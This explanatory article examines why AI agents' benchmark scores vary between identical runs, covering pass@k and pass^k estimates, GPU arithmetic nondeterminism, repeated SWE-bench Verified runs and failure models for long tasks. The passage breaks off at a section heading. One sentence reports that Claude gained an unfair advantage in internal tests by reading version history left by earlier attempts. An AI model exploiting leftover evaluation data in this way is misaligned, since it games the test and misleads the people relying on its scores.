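# Run-to-run variance of agent benchmark results on long multi-step tasks

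## How an agent's success rate is measured and why it can change

Run-to-run variance is how much an AI agent's benchmark score changes when the agent repeats the benchmark under the same settings. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads an instruction, uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, and uses the results to pick its next action. A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks with a way to check each result. Developers use the scores to choose between models and to judge whether a change to an agent helped, often based on differences of only two or three percentage points. Most papers still report a score from a single pass over the list, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

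### One repair task, from instruction to grade

Django is a Python framework for building websites, and its Paginator component splits a long list into pages. About fifteen years ago, in *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*, mlhamel asked Django's developers for a more natural way to loop over those pages and suggested three lines of code to do it. The developers rejected the request, then accepted it about nine years later.

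That request is now a benchmark task. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 such cases from 12 Python projects. In each case, the model receives the text of the request and the codebase from before the fix, and has to edit the code. A grader, which is whatever decides if an attempt succeeds, then applies the edit and runs the project's tests. At least one test fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else broke. The model never sees the tests, and its attempt succeeds only if all of them pass. Debian's copy of a later Django version contains a test for the Paginator feature. It puts three items into pages of two, loops over the result, and expects items 1 and 2 on the first page and item 3 on the second.

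A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model that executes its actions, passes it the results of its tools and decides when to stop. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together. An attempt is one execution of the agent on one task, from the instruction to the graded result, and its trajectory is the full record of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. A run is one pass over the whole benchmark, with one attempt at every task.

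Bjarnason and colleagues published parts of two attempts at the Paginator task by the same agent, the open model Qwen3-32B in a small harness. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. At token 94, one attempt continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first then searched inside a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first attempt found the right file but failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues read this as a small difference that grew into opposite outcomes. However, two attempts are too few to establish that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, since another attempt that began with the single-file search might well have put the method in the right place.

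### Where chance enters

The most familiar source of randomness is token sampling. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Before each step of a long task, the model reads its earlier text and the results of its earlier actions, so a pick that changes an early command also changes the model's input at every later step.

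Results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, the setting used for both Paginator attempts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining randomness to the way companies serve models. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and according to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause is that server load, and therefore batch size, keeps changing. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different result, and a change in batch size can change the order. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks.

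Tools and environments also vary between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow responses, rate limits and unstable services among the causes. Some benchmark environments include a language model. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), customer-service agents dealt with a simulated customer played by GPT-4, which phrased the same complaint differently each time. Data left over from earlier attempts can also affect results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts.

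Limits on time and memory can also change the success rate. The test system stops an attempt that takes too long or uses too much memory, so a sequence of actions that finished in time one day can time out the next if the machine is busy. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recalibrated these limits for version 4.0 and got fewer timeouts and less measurement noise.

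The last source of variance is the grader. Tests usually give the same result on the same code, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. When a language model does the grading, its verdicts vary for the same reasons the agent's actions do.

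A test can give consistent results and still reject correct work. In one task that OpenAI examined, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a correct repair fails unless the agent happens to pick that name. Such a test lowers the agent's chance of success equally in every run. If it lowers the chance to zero, the task contributes no run-to-run variance, even though its score is wrong.

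### Three ways to count successes

An attempt at task i succeeds with probability p_i, which varies widely between tasks in the same benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) shows three programming problems that an early OpenAI model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Three summary numbers are in common use:

- pass@1 is the average of p_i over all tasks, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
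- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the average of (p_i)^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

On the problem with a 0.17 success rate, the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 84% of the time. Repeated attempts are useful when the successful one can be identified, for example by running tests on code. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for the opposite situation, in which an agent serves many customers and must succeed with each one.

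Nobody knows p_i exactly. What an experimenter has is c successes in m attempts at each task. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, with zero when b is larger than a, the standard estimates are averages over tasks of the following:

pass@1: c / m

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For each task, pass@k is estimated as the share of all possible groups of k attempts among the m that contain at least one success, and pass^k as the share that contain only successes. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks four times each and solves them 4, 2 and 0 times. Its pass@1 is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. For k = 2, the four attempts at each task form six pairs. On the second task, one pair has two failures and one has two successes, so the task scores 5/6 for pass@2 and 1/6 for pass^2. The first task scores 1 on both measures and the third scores 0,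 so the averages are 0.61 for pass@2 and 0.39 for pass^2.

For the middle task, putting c/m straight into the definitions gives 0.75 instead of 0.83 for pass@2, and 0.25 instead of 0.17 for pass^2. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased for pass@k. In effect, it lets the same attempt count twice within a group, which makes attempts look more alike than they are.

A related mistake is to estimate pass^k by raising a benchmark's average success rate to the power k. Anthropic's example of an agent with a 75% success rate and a 42% chance of three successes in a row is correct for a single task. But if an agent always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and solves each of the others half the time, its average is still 75% while its pass^3 is 56%. The same effect appears in Yao and colleagues' results, where GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt and had a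 pass^8 of about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must have solved a good part of the tasks almost every time and been unreliable on the rest.

### How far one run's score can move

Only the unreliable tasks make the score move. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average outcome on task i is p_i. A success lies 1 − p_i away from that average and happens with probability p_i, while a failure lies p_i away and happens with probability 1 − p_i. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

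p_i (1 − p_i)² + (1 − p_i) p_i² = p_i (1 − p_i).

This is the within-task variance. It is largest, at 0.25, for a task that the agent solves half the time, and zero for a task that it always or never solves. A run's score is the sum of N outcomes divided by N. If the outcomes are independent their variances add, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N²:

variance of one run's score = [ sum of p_i (1 − p_i) ] / N²

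The run-to-run standard deviation is the square root of this variance. For example, an agent might average 50% on each of three imaginary 500-task benchmarks. If every task has a success probability of 0.5, the sum is 125, the variance is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. If the agent always solves 200 tasks, never solves another 200 and has an even chance on the remaining 100, the sum drops to 25 and the standard deviation to 1.0 point. If it always solves 250 tasks and never solves the other 250, every run scores exactly 50%. The average score therefore gives only an upper limit on the spread.

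Two attempts per task are enough for a decent estimate of the spread itself. Since pass@1 is the average of p_i and pass^2 is the average of p_i², their difference is the average of p_i (1 − p_i), and so

variance of one run's score = (pass@1 − pass^2) / N.

With two runs, the variance can be estimated by counting the tasks that succeeded in one run and failed in the other. If there are D such tasks, the estimated variance is D / (2N²). In the second imaginary benchmark, D will be about 50, which recovers the standard deviation of 1.0 point. Chance variation in D, such as 45 or 55 instead of 50, only changes the estimate to 0.95 or 1.05. Comparing just the two total scores is much less reliable, because they can easily be equal even when dozens of tasks have different outcomes in the two runs.

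The derivation assumes that task results are independent, but problems in the test infrastructure can make them dependent. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several attempts fail together. Suppose a server fault makes the same ten tasks fail in half of all runs, those tasks succeed in the other half, and the results of all other tasks never change. The formula treats the ten results as independent and predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 1.0 points, because the ten tasks all fail or succeed together.

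### This list of tasks, or tasks like these

So far the list of tasks has stayed fixed, and the only question was what the agent would score if it took the same test again. Someone who wants to know how good the agent is at repairing software in general has a second source of uncertainty, since the benchmark could have contained other tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population. For n tasks with T attempts at each, the variance of the average score as an estimate for that population has two parts, which Mustahsan and colleagues write out for agents:

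variance = (between-task variance) / n + (within-task variance) / (nT)

Between-task variance is the variance of the success probabilities p_i across tasks, and within-task variance here is the average of p_i (1 − p_i). The intraclass correlation, discussed later with the GAIA benchmark, is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the two. Running more attempts per task reduces only the within-task contribution to the total variance. In Miller's example, where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one attempt per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

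The three imaginary benchmarks come out quite differently under this second question. Each row gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| The agent's 500 tasks | One run, same list | One run, wider population | Very many runs, wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 200 always solved, 200 never, 100 at 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 250 always solved, 250 never | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

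Even if an agent gets the same score every time it runs a benchmark, that score can still have an error of 2.2 points as an estimate of the agent's success rate on tasks in general. Repeating the benchmark does not reduce this error.

The two errors can be far apart in real results. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of software tasks in many programming languages, Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 36.11% and a pass@3 of 36.67% on 60 Python tasks. With three attempts at each task, this means the model solved 21 tasks every time, one task twice and the other 38 never. The run-to-run standard deviation works out at about 1 point, while the published standard error, which covers the choice of tasks, is 6.20 points. The model's results varied much more between attempts on 60 tasks in the Go language, where it solved 15.00% per attempt and 25.00% at least once in three attempts. The run-to-run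 standard deviation there works out at about 3 points, and the standard error is 3.92 points.

Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if each came from a different question. Mustahsan and colleagues repeat the warning but also give a pooled formula for the standard error, the square root of s(1 − s) / (nT) for an average score s. This formula is correct only if every task is equally hard. For the Python tasks, it gives 3.6 points. This is far too small for the wider population, where the standard error is 6.2 points, and far too large for the fixed list, where the average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

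### Random spread and systematic shifts

All these formulas describe one agent in one setup. Changing the setup can change the success probabilities, which shifts the average around which individual runs scatter. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. Although the title uses the word "noise", more runs in either setup would only have measured this gap more precisely.

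Claude Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench is an extreme case of a score changing with the evaluation setup. The model first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Repeating the first setup a hundred times would have reduced the random error in the score but would not have corrected these problems.

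Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores also changes the setup, and Miller advises against it. In a simple model of true/false questions, temperature 0 turns every success probability above one half into 1 and every one below it into 0. This removes the within-task variance, but when the probabilities start out spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. When the probabilities start out spread evenly from one third to 1, temperature 0 raises the average from 67% to 75%.

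## SWE-bench Verified: ten identical runs of 500 repair tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variance on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from SWE-bench. Three software developers checked each task for vague requests and unsuitable tests, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks still contain errors. It leaves 16 tasks out of its own evaluations that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access.

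The experiment used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3-32B is a general model. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training as a coding agent. Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote the first, nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models could have trained in it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train the model. An attempt could make up to 500 tool calls in nano-agent and up to 100 in R2E-Gym.

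Every combination ran at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the twelve setups produced 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls.

### Scores from 120 runs

Scores in the table are percentages of tasks solved, and the last three columns are in percentage points. The last column is the standard deviation that would result if all 500 tasks were equally hard for the agent and their results were independent. For an average score s, this is the square root of s(1 − s)/500.

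| Model | Harness | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Best run minus worst | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
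| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest spread, from 60.6% in its worst run to 66.6% in its best. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs, and ten runs usually span about three standard deviations, so the standard deviation is better for comparing with other experiments. With only ten runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so most of the differences between rows in the standard deviation column could be chance.

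The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent.

The choice of harness affected the score much more than run-to-run variation did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

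### Why the spread is smaller than it could be

Every standard deviation in the table is lower than it would be if all tasks were equally hard, usually much lower. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, it is 1.5 points rather than 2.1. The difference comes from tasks that the agent almost always or almost never solves.

Repeated attempts confirm this. Bjarnason and colleagues give pass@5 and pass^5 for two of the setups, each at its recommended temperature. The table compares these with the values expected if all tasks were equally hard.

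| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| The same, if all tasks were equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the expected share of tasks on which five attempts include both a success and a failure. This share is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. On the rest, all five attempts end the same way. (The largest gain from retrying in any setup was Devstral-2's in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where pass@5 was 24.9 points above pass@1.)

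These shares also give a second estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation. If an attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result in five attempts is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. Writing v for the within-task variance p(1 − p), this simplifies to

chance of a mixed result = 5v(1 − v).

Since v is at most 0.25, the chance lies between 3.75v and 5v. For DeepSWE-preview, the average v must therefore lie between 0.374/5 = 0.075 and 0.374/3.75 = 0.100. Dividing these bounds by 500 tasks and taking the square root gives a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.4 points. The same calculation for Devstral-2 gives 1.0 to 1.2 points.

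The whole-benchmark scores had standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1 points, which agree well with the calculation given how imprecisely ten runs estimate a standard deviation. The calculation assumes that tasks are independent. Server faults that made many tasks fail together would have pushed the observed spread well above the calculated one, so such faults cannot have contributed much to the variance in these two setups.

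A smaller experiment shows the same pattern with a newer model. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one mildly rude. They ran GLM-5.1 five times on the resulting 32 test points, choosing it as a mid-range model that would expose variance. It passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15 points, failed in all five on one point, and had mixed results on the other 16.

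Half the benchmark, 16 of 32 tasks, was unstable, although Podivilov and colleagues describe the variance as concentrated in a small set of unstable points. Over the same number of attempts, the two SWE-bench agents had mixed results on a minority of tasks. The number of unstable tasks evidently depends on how closely their difficulty matches the agent's ability, and scores will be noisier on a benchmark where the agent could either pass or fail most tasks.

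AgentLens also shows how a summary score can hide instability. Its main result, a quality index from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 over the five runs. The index is the average of six measures, including the pass rate on the automatic checks. Based on the results on the 32 points, the pass rate alone should have a standard deviation of about 6 points, but a 6-point change in it moves the index by only 1. Even so, the pass rate accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index, and most of the rest came from scores that a language model assigned.

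### Temperature 0 did not steady the scores

Lowering the temperature to 0 increased the standard deviation in four of the six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two, which Bjarnason and colleagues call counter-intuitive. This result is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, because the average variance was only about 1.5 times as high, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. But the results make it unlikely that temperature 0 reduces the variance by much.

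It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while the other two models' averages changed by less than 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems.

Loops may be part of the explanation. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so it has no random choice to get it out of a loop. *AgentReplay* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on two coding tasks, with 50 attempts at each at temperature 0. The model got stuck repeating tool calls and text without making progress in 31 of the 50 attempts at a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, but in none of the attempts at a task from Astropy, an astronomy library.

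### How identical requests get different answers

Differences in a model's text at temperature 0 start with rounding. Most models compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125, so any result in between rounds to one of them.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a sum, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. That is more than half the distance from 1 to the next available number, so adding 1 gives 1.0078125. If the computer instead adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

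A language model computes sums like these with thousands of terms, and the graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among many cores. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch of requests is large. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and add up the partial results, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. Dividing the model among more GPUs or using another type of GPU can also change the order.

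Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, which determines which parallel computation finishes first. Thinking Machines disputes this for the computations that language models normally use to produce text. It repeated the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got bitwise identical results. However, multiplying a single row on its own gave a different answer from multiplying that row as part of a larger batch. On this account, a server given exactly the same set of requests would always return the same answers, and the variation comes from other users' requests in the batch. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues are compatible with either view, since they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

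In one example from Yuan and colleagues, rounding changed which token the model ranked as most likely. Two answers to the same question were identical until the model chose between "know" and "have". "Know" was ahead in one answer, by 49.75% to 43.91%, and "have" was ahead in the other, by 46.65% to 46.64%. The answers differed from that point on.

Such near-ties are common enough that long answers rarely stay identical. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0 in twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The BF16 standard deviation is not far below the spread on SWE-bench Verified, even though the model gave single answers and used no tools.

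The effect also appears without any deliberate change of hardware. Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

### Servers that always repeat themselves

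Thinking Machines then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but the server was slower. A test workload that took 26 seconds on the standard server took 42 seconds on the improved batch-invariant version.

Newer methods have reduced this slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) achieves batch invariance at 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used server programs. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding to control the shape of each computation, and processes 15–324% more text in the same time than batch-invariant serving.

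*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports the closest test on agents, using episodes of several turns. Each request ran by itself, so batch size could not vary. The episodes repeated token for token when prefix caching was off. With prefix caching, the server stores its computations for text it has already read, which saves a lot of work for an agent that resends its whole history at every step. Switching it on made the answers diverge again, because the server then processed a different number of tokens at once. A deterministic server for agents therefore has to handle caching as well as batch size.

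The existing runs cannot show how much of the spread at temperature 0 comes from arithmetic and how much from tools, time limits and the test machines. Repeated SWE-bench runs on a batch-invariant server would show this, but no one seems to have published any.

Even on a perfectly repeatable server, chance can affect an agent's score and so distort comparisons between agents. Suppose an agent has an even chance on each of 100 tasks because tiny rounding differences decide whether it succeeds. On a deterministic server it will solve the same 50 or so tasks every time, and the run-to-run standard deviation will be zero. But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that determinism does not carry over to a different GPU or software version. Another laboratory with other machines would get a different set of solved tasks and a different score, which would be just as repeatable.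 Repeating the run on the same server would not reveal this variation. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend several runs at a temperature above 0 when there is enough computing power, and FP32 when only one run at temperature 0 is feasible.

### A comparison of first attempts on web projects

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) found the same instability while testing something else. Its benchmark, Web-Bench, has 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, and each task builds on the code from the previous ones. An agent gets two attempts at each task. In some runs, a simulated user inspected the web page after a failed first attempt and told the agent what was wrong.

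This feedback arrives only after the first attempt, so Yang and colleagues used the first attempts as a control. They compared a run with feedback to one without it, both using MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0. The first attempt's result differed between the two runs in 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). For a second model, GLM-5, it differed in 104 of 820 (12.7%).

These numbers probably overstate how many tasks flipped by chance. If an agent fails a task twice, Web-Bench skips the rest of the project and counts those tasks as failures, so one early failure can produce a series of flips. In a project about tables, the agent passed seven tasks at the first attempt in one run and none in the other. The feedback can also affect later first attempts, because an agent that passes a task with its help goes on to tasks it would otherwise never have reached. Yang and colleagues mention a project in which one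 such pass let the agent reach eight more tasks.

The projects without a simulated user are a better control. In one, built with the web framework Next.js, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50% to 0% between the runs, and in another it fell from 30% to 0%. Large swings therefore occur at temperature 0 on this benchmark even without a simulated user, although the stopping rule magnifies them.

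Yang and colleagues searched their logs for causes of the variance. Sometimes the agent contacted a web server before it had finished starting, got an error and tried a different repair. A 60-second limit on commands stopped some steps in one run but not in the other. Directory listings came back in a different order, which led the agent to edit different files first. They conclude that the variance comes from tool use rather than the model's sampling. But both models ran on outside companies' servers, where batch sizes vary, so differences in arithmetic could also have contributed.

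### From one token to a different result

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how early attempts at the same task diverge. They treated each trajectory, including tool output, as a single sequence of tokens and recorded the first position at which two attempts differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Attempts typically split within the first 1% of the trajectory.

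They argue that these early differences lead to different commands, different tool results and eventually different repairs. In their worked example, the Paginator task, the two attempts split at token 94, about three times the median for that setup.

The mechanism is plausible, but the early split between attempts is not evidence that the split decides results. Attempts that generate long text with some randomness will split early, even if the agent solves every task every time. If two attempts choose the same next token 87% of the time, half of all pairs will have separated by token 5. Even with 98.8% agreement, half will have separated by token 56, and practically none will still be identical after 1,000 tokens.

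The benchmark results suggest that most splits don't change whether a task is solved. The mixed-result shares above imply that two attempts have opposite results on only 15–20% of tasks for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, and 11–14% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. On most tasks, the attempts take different routes but either both succeed or both fail.

Runs that split later did not have steadier scores either. Lowering DeepSWE-preview's temperature from 1.0 to 0 in nano-agent moved the median token at which runs split from 5 to 56, but the standard deviation of the scores stayed at 1.0 point.

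A direct test of the cascade would start new attempts from the point where two trajectories separate. For the Paginator task, an experimenter could restart the agent 20 times from each of the two wordings at token 94. A much higher success rate in one group would mean the wording mattered, while similar success rates would mean the result depended on something later. Bjarnason and colleagues support the link between early wording and final result mainly with this one pair of attempts.

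Pan and colleagues' 50 repetitions show more fully how much attempts can differ, although the study measured the course of each attempt and not its success rate. On the SymPy task, the standard deviation of the number of output tokens was slightly larger than the average, and the longest attempt produced 7.67 times the average. The Astropy attempts, which used the same model and settings, varied less, with a standard deviation of 43% of the average. Success rates are also much more predictable on some tasks than on others.

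The evidence supports a more modest version of the cascade. An early difference is enough to turn two attempts into separate draws, but how often their results differ depends on the agent's chance of solving the task. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer trajectories to amplify the variance, but they did not test this, since all their runs used the same 500 tasks.

### Newer models

All three models in the ten-run experiment date from 2025. Comparable published sets of runs do not seem to exist for the strongest models of late 2026. The repeated runs of 2026 models, such as GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, are fewer and use other benchmarks.

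Single runs also remain common in research on software repair. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026) tests whether a diagnosis of the fault helps agents repair code. Its main experiment runs each configuration once per task. With Qwen3.5, it adds two runs of every agent's baseline version and two of the version with diagnoses. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it adds only one run of the version with diagnoses.

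Stronger models should have steadier scores on SWE-bench Verified because fewer tasks have outcomes that could change from run to run. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation can be at most about 1.0 point at an average score of 95%, compared with 2.2 points at 50%. But the differences between the best models also shrink near the top of the scale, so steadier scores do not necessarily make these models easier to rank.

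## Long workflows: how the spread changes as tasks get longer

Bjarnason and colleagues expected scores to be noisier on longer trajectories, since each extra step is another chance for two attempts to diverge. This holds only up to a point, because if a task is so long that an agent fails it every time, the result doesn't vary between attempts.

### A chain of steps that can each fail

Suppose a task takes T steps, each step fails independently with probability e, and any failed step makes the whole attempt fail. The agent succeeds with probability p = (1 − e)^T, and the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). The table shows these values for e = 1%. The last column is the run-to-run standard deviation, in percentage points, for a benchmark of 100 such tasks.

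| Steps | Chance of success | Variance of one attempt | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.2 |

As tasks get longer, the variance of the score rises and then falls. It peaks when the agent succeeds half the time, at about 0.69/e steps, where e is the per-step error rate. The standard deviation keeps growing relative to the average score, however. At 300 steps it is almost half the average, so runs that score 3% and 7% could easily come from the same agent.

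A better agent can have a noisier score on long tasks. If the per-step error rate e drops from 1% to 0.5%, the variance on 10-step tasks falls from 0.09 to 0.05, but on 300-step tasks it rises from 0.05 to 0.17 as the success rate goes from 5% to 22%.

### Repaired errors and linked errors

Real agents can undo some of their mistakes, which moves the range of highest variance to longer tasks. If an agent repairs 80% of its errors, the share of steps that do lasting damage falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time grows from 69 steps to about 346. At 300 steps this agent succeeds 55% of the time, so the variance of its results is close to the maximum.

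Errors at different steps can also be linked. In an extreme case, an agent might misread the instruction in 1% of its attempts and then get every step wrong, but make no errors in the other 99%. Each step still fails 1% of the time, yet the agent succeeds in 99% of attempts at a task of any length. When errors cluster in the same attempts, more attempts are free of them, so success on long tasks is higher than the independent model predicts.

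Clustered errors can also lower the chance of success, because an agent that stays confused after one mistake is less likely to repair it. This is a disadvantage only relative to an agent that recovers, since in the simple model the first error ends the attempt anyway. Recovery and clustering affect the variance of a pass/fail result only by changing p, the probability that a run passes.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

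In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that real agents behave roughly like the simple model, with a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Under Ord's hypothesis, this time horizon is a half-life, so an agent that solves half of all one-hour tasks should solve a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

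*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues) reports that the horizon of the leading models rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. If a model with a sixteen-hour horizon failed at a constant rate throughout a task, it would solve about 96% of one-hour tasks, and its results on them would hardly vary between runs. Its results would vary most on tasks that take a person sixteen hours, where it would succeed about half the time.

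Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls over the course of a task. If so, agents do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, its results vary substantially between runs across a wider range of task lengths. A standard model of this is the Weibull curve, p = 0.5^((t/h)^k), where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon (the length at which the agent succeeds half the time) and k is below 1. If k is 0.6, for illustration, success at a tenth of the horizon is 84%, compared with 93% under a constant failure rate, and success at four times the horizon is 20%, compared with 6%. The variance is more than twice as high at both lengths.

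The failure rate per step in such data can fall as tasks get longer because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents do not become more careful as they go. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 2%. Average success is 90% at 10 steps and 28% at 300 steps. A single constant rate that fits the 10-step result would predict only 4% at 300 steps. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so the average failure rate appears to fall with length even though it is constant within every task.

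### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

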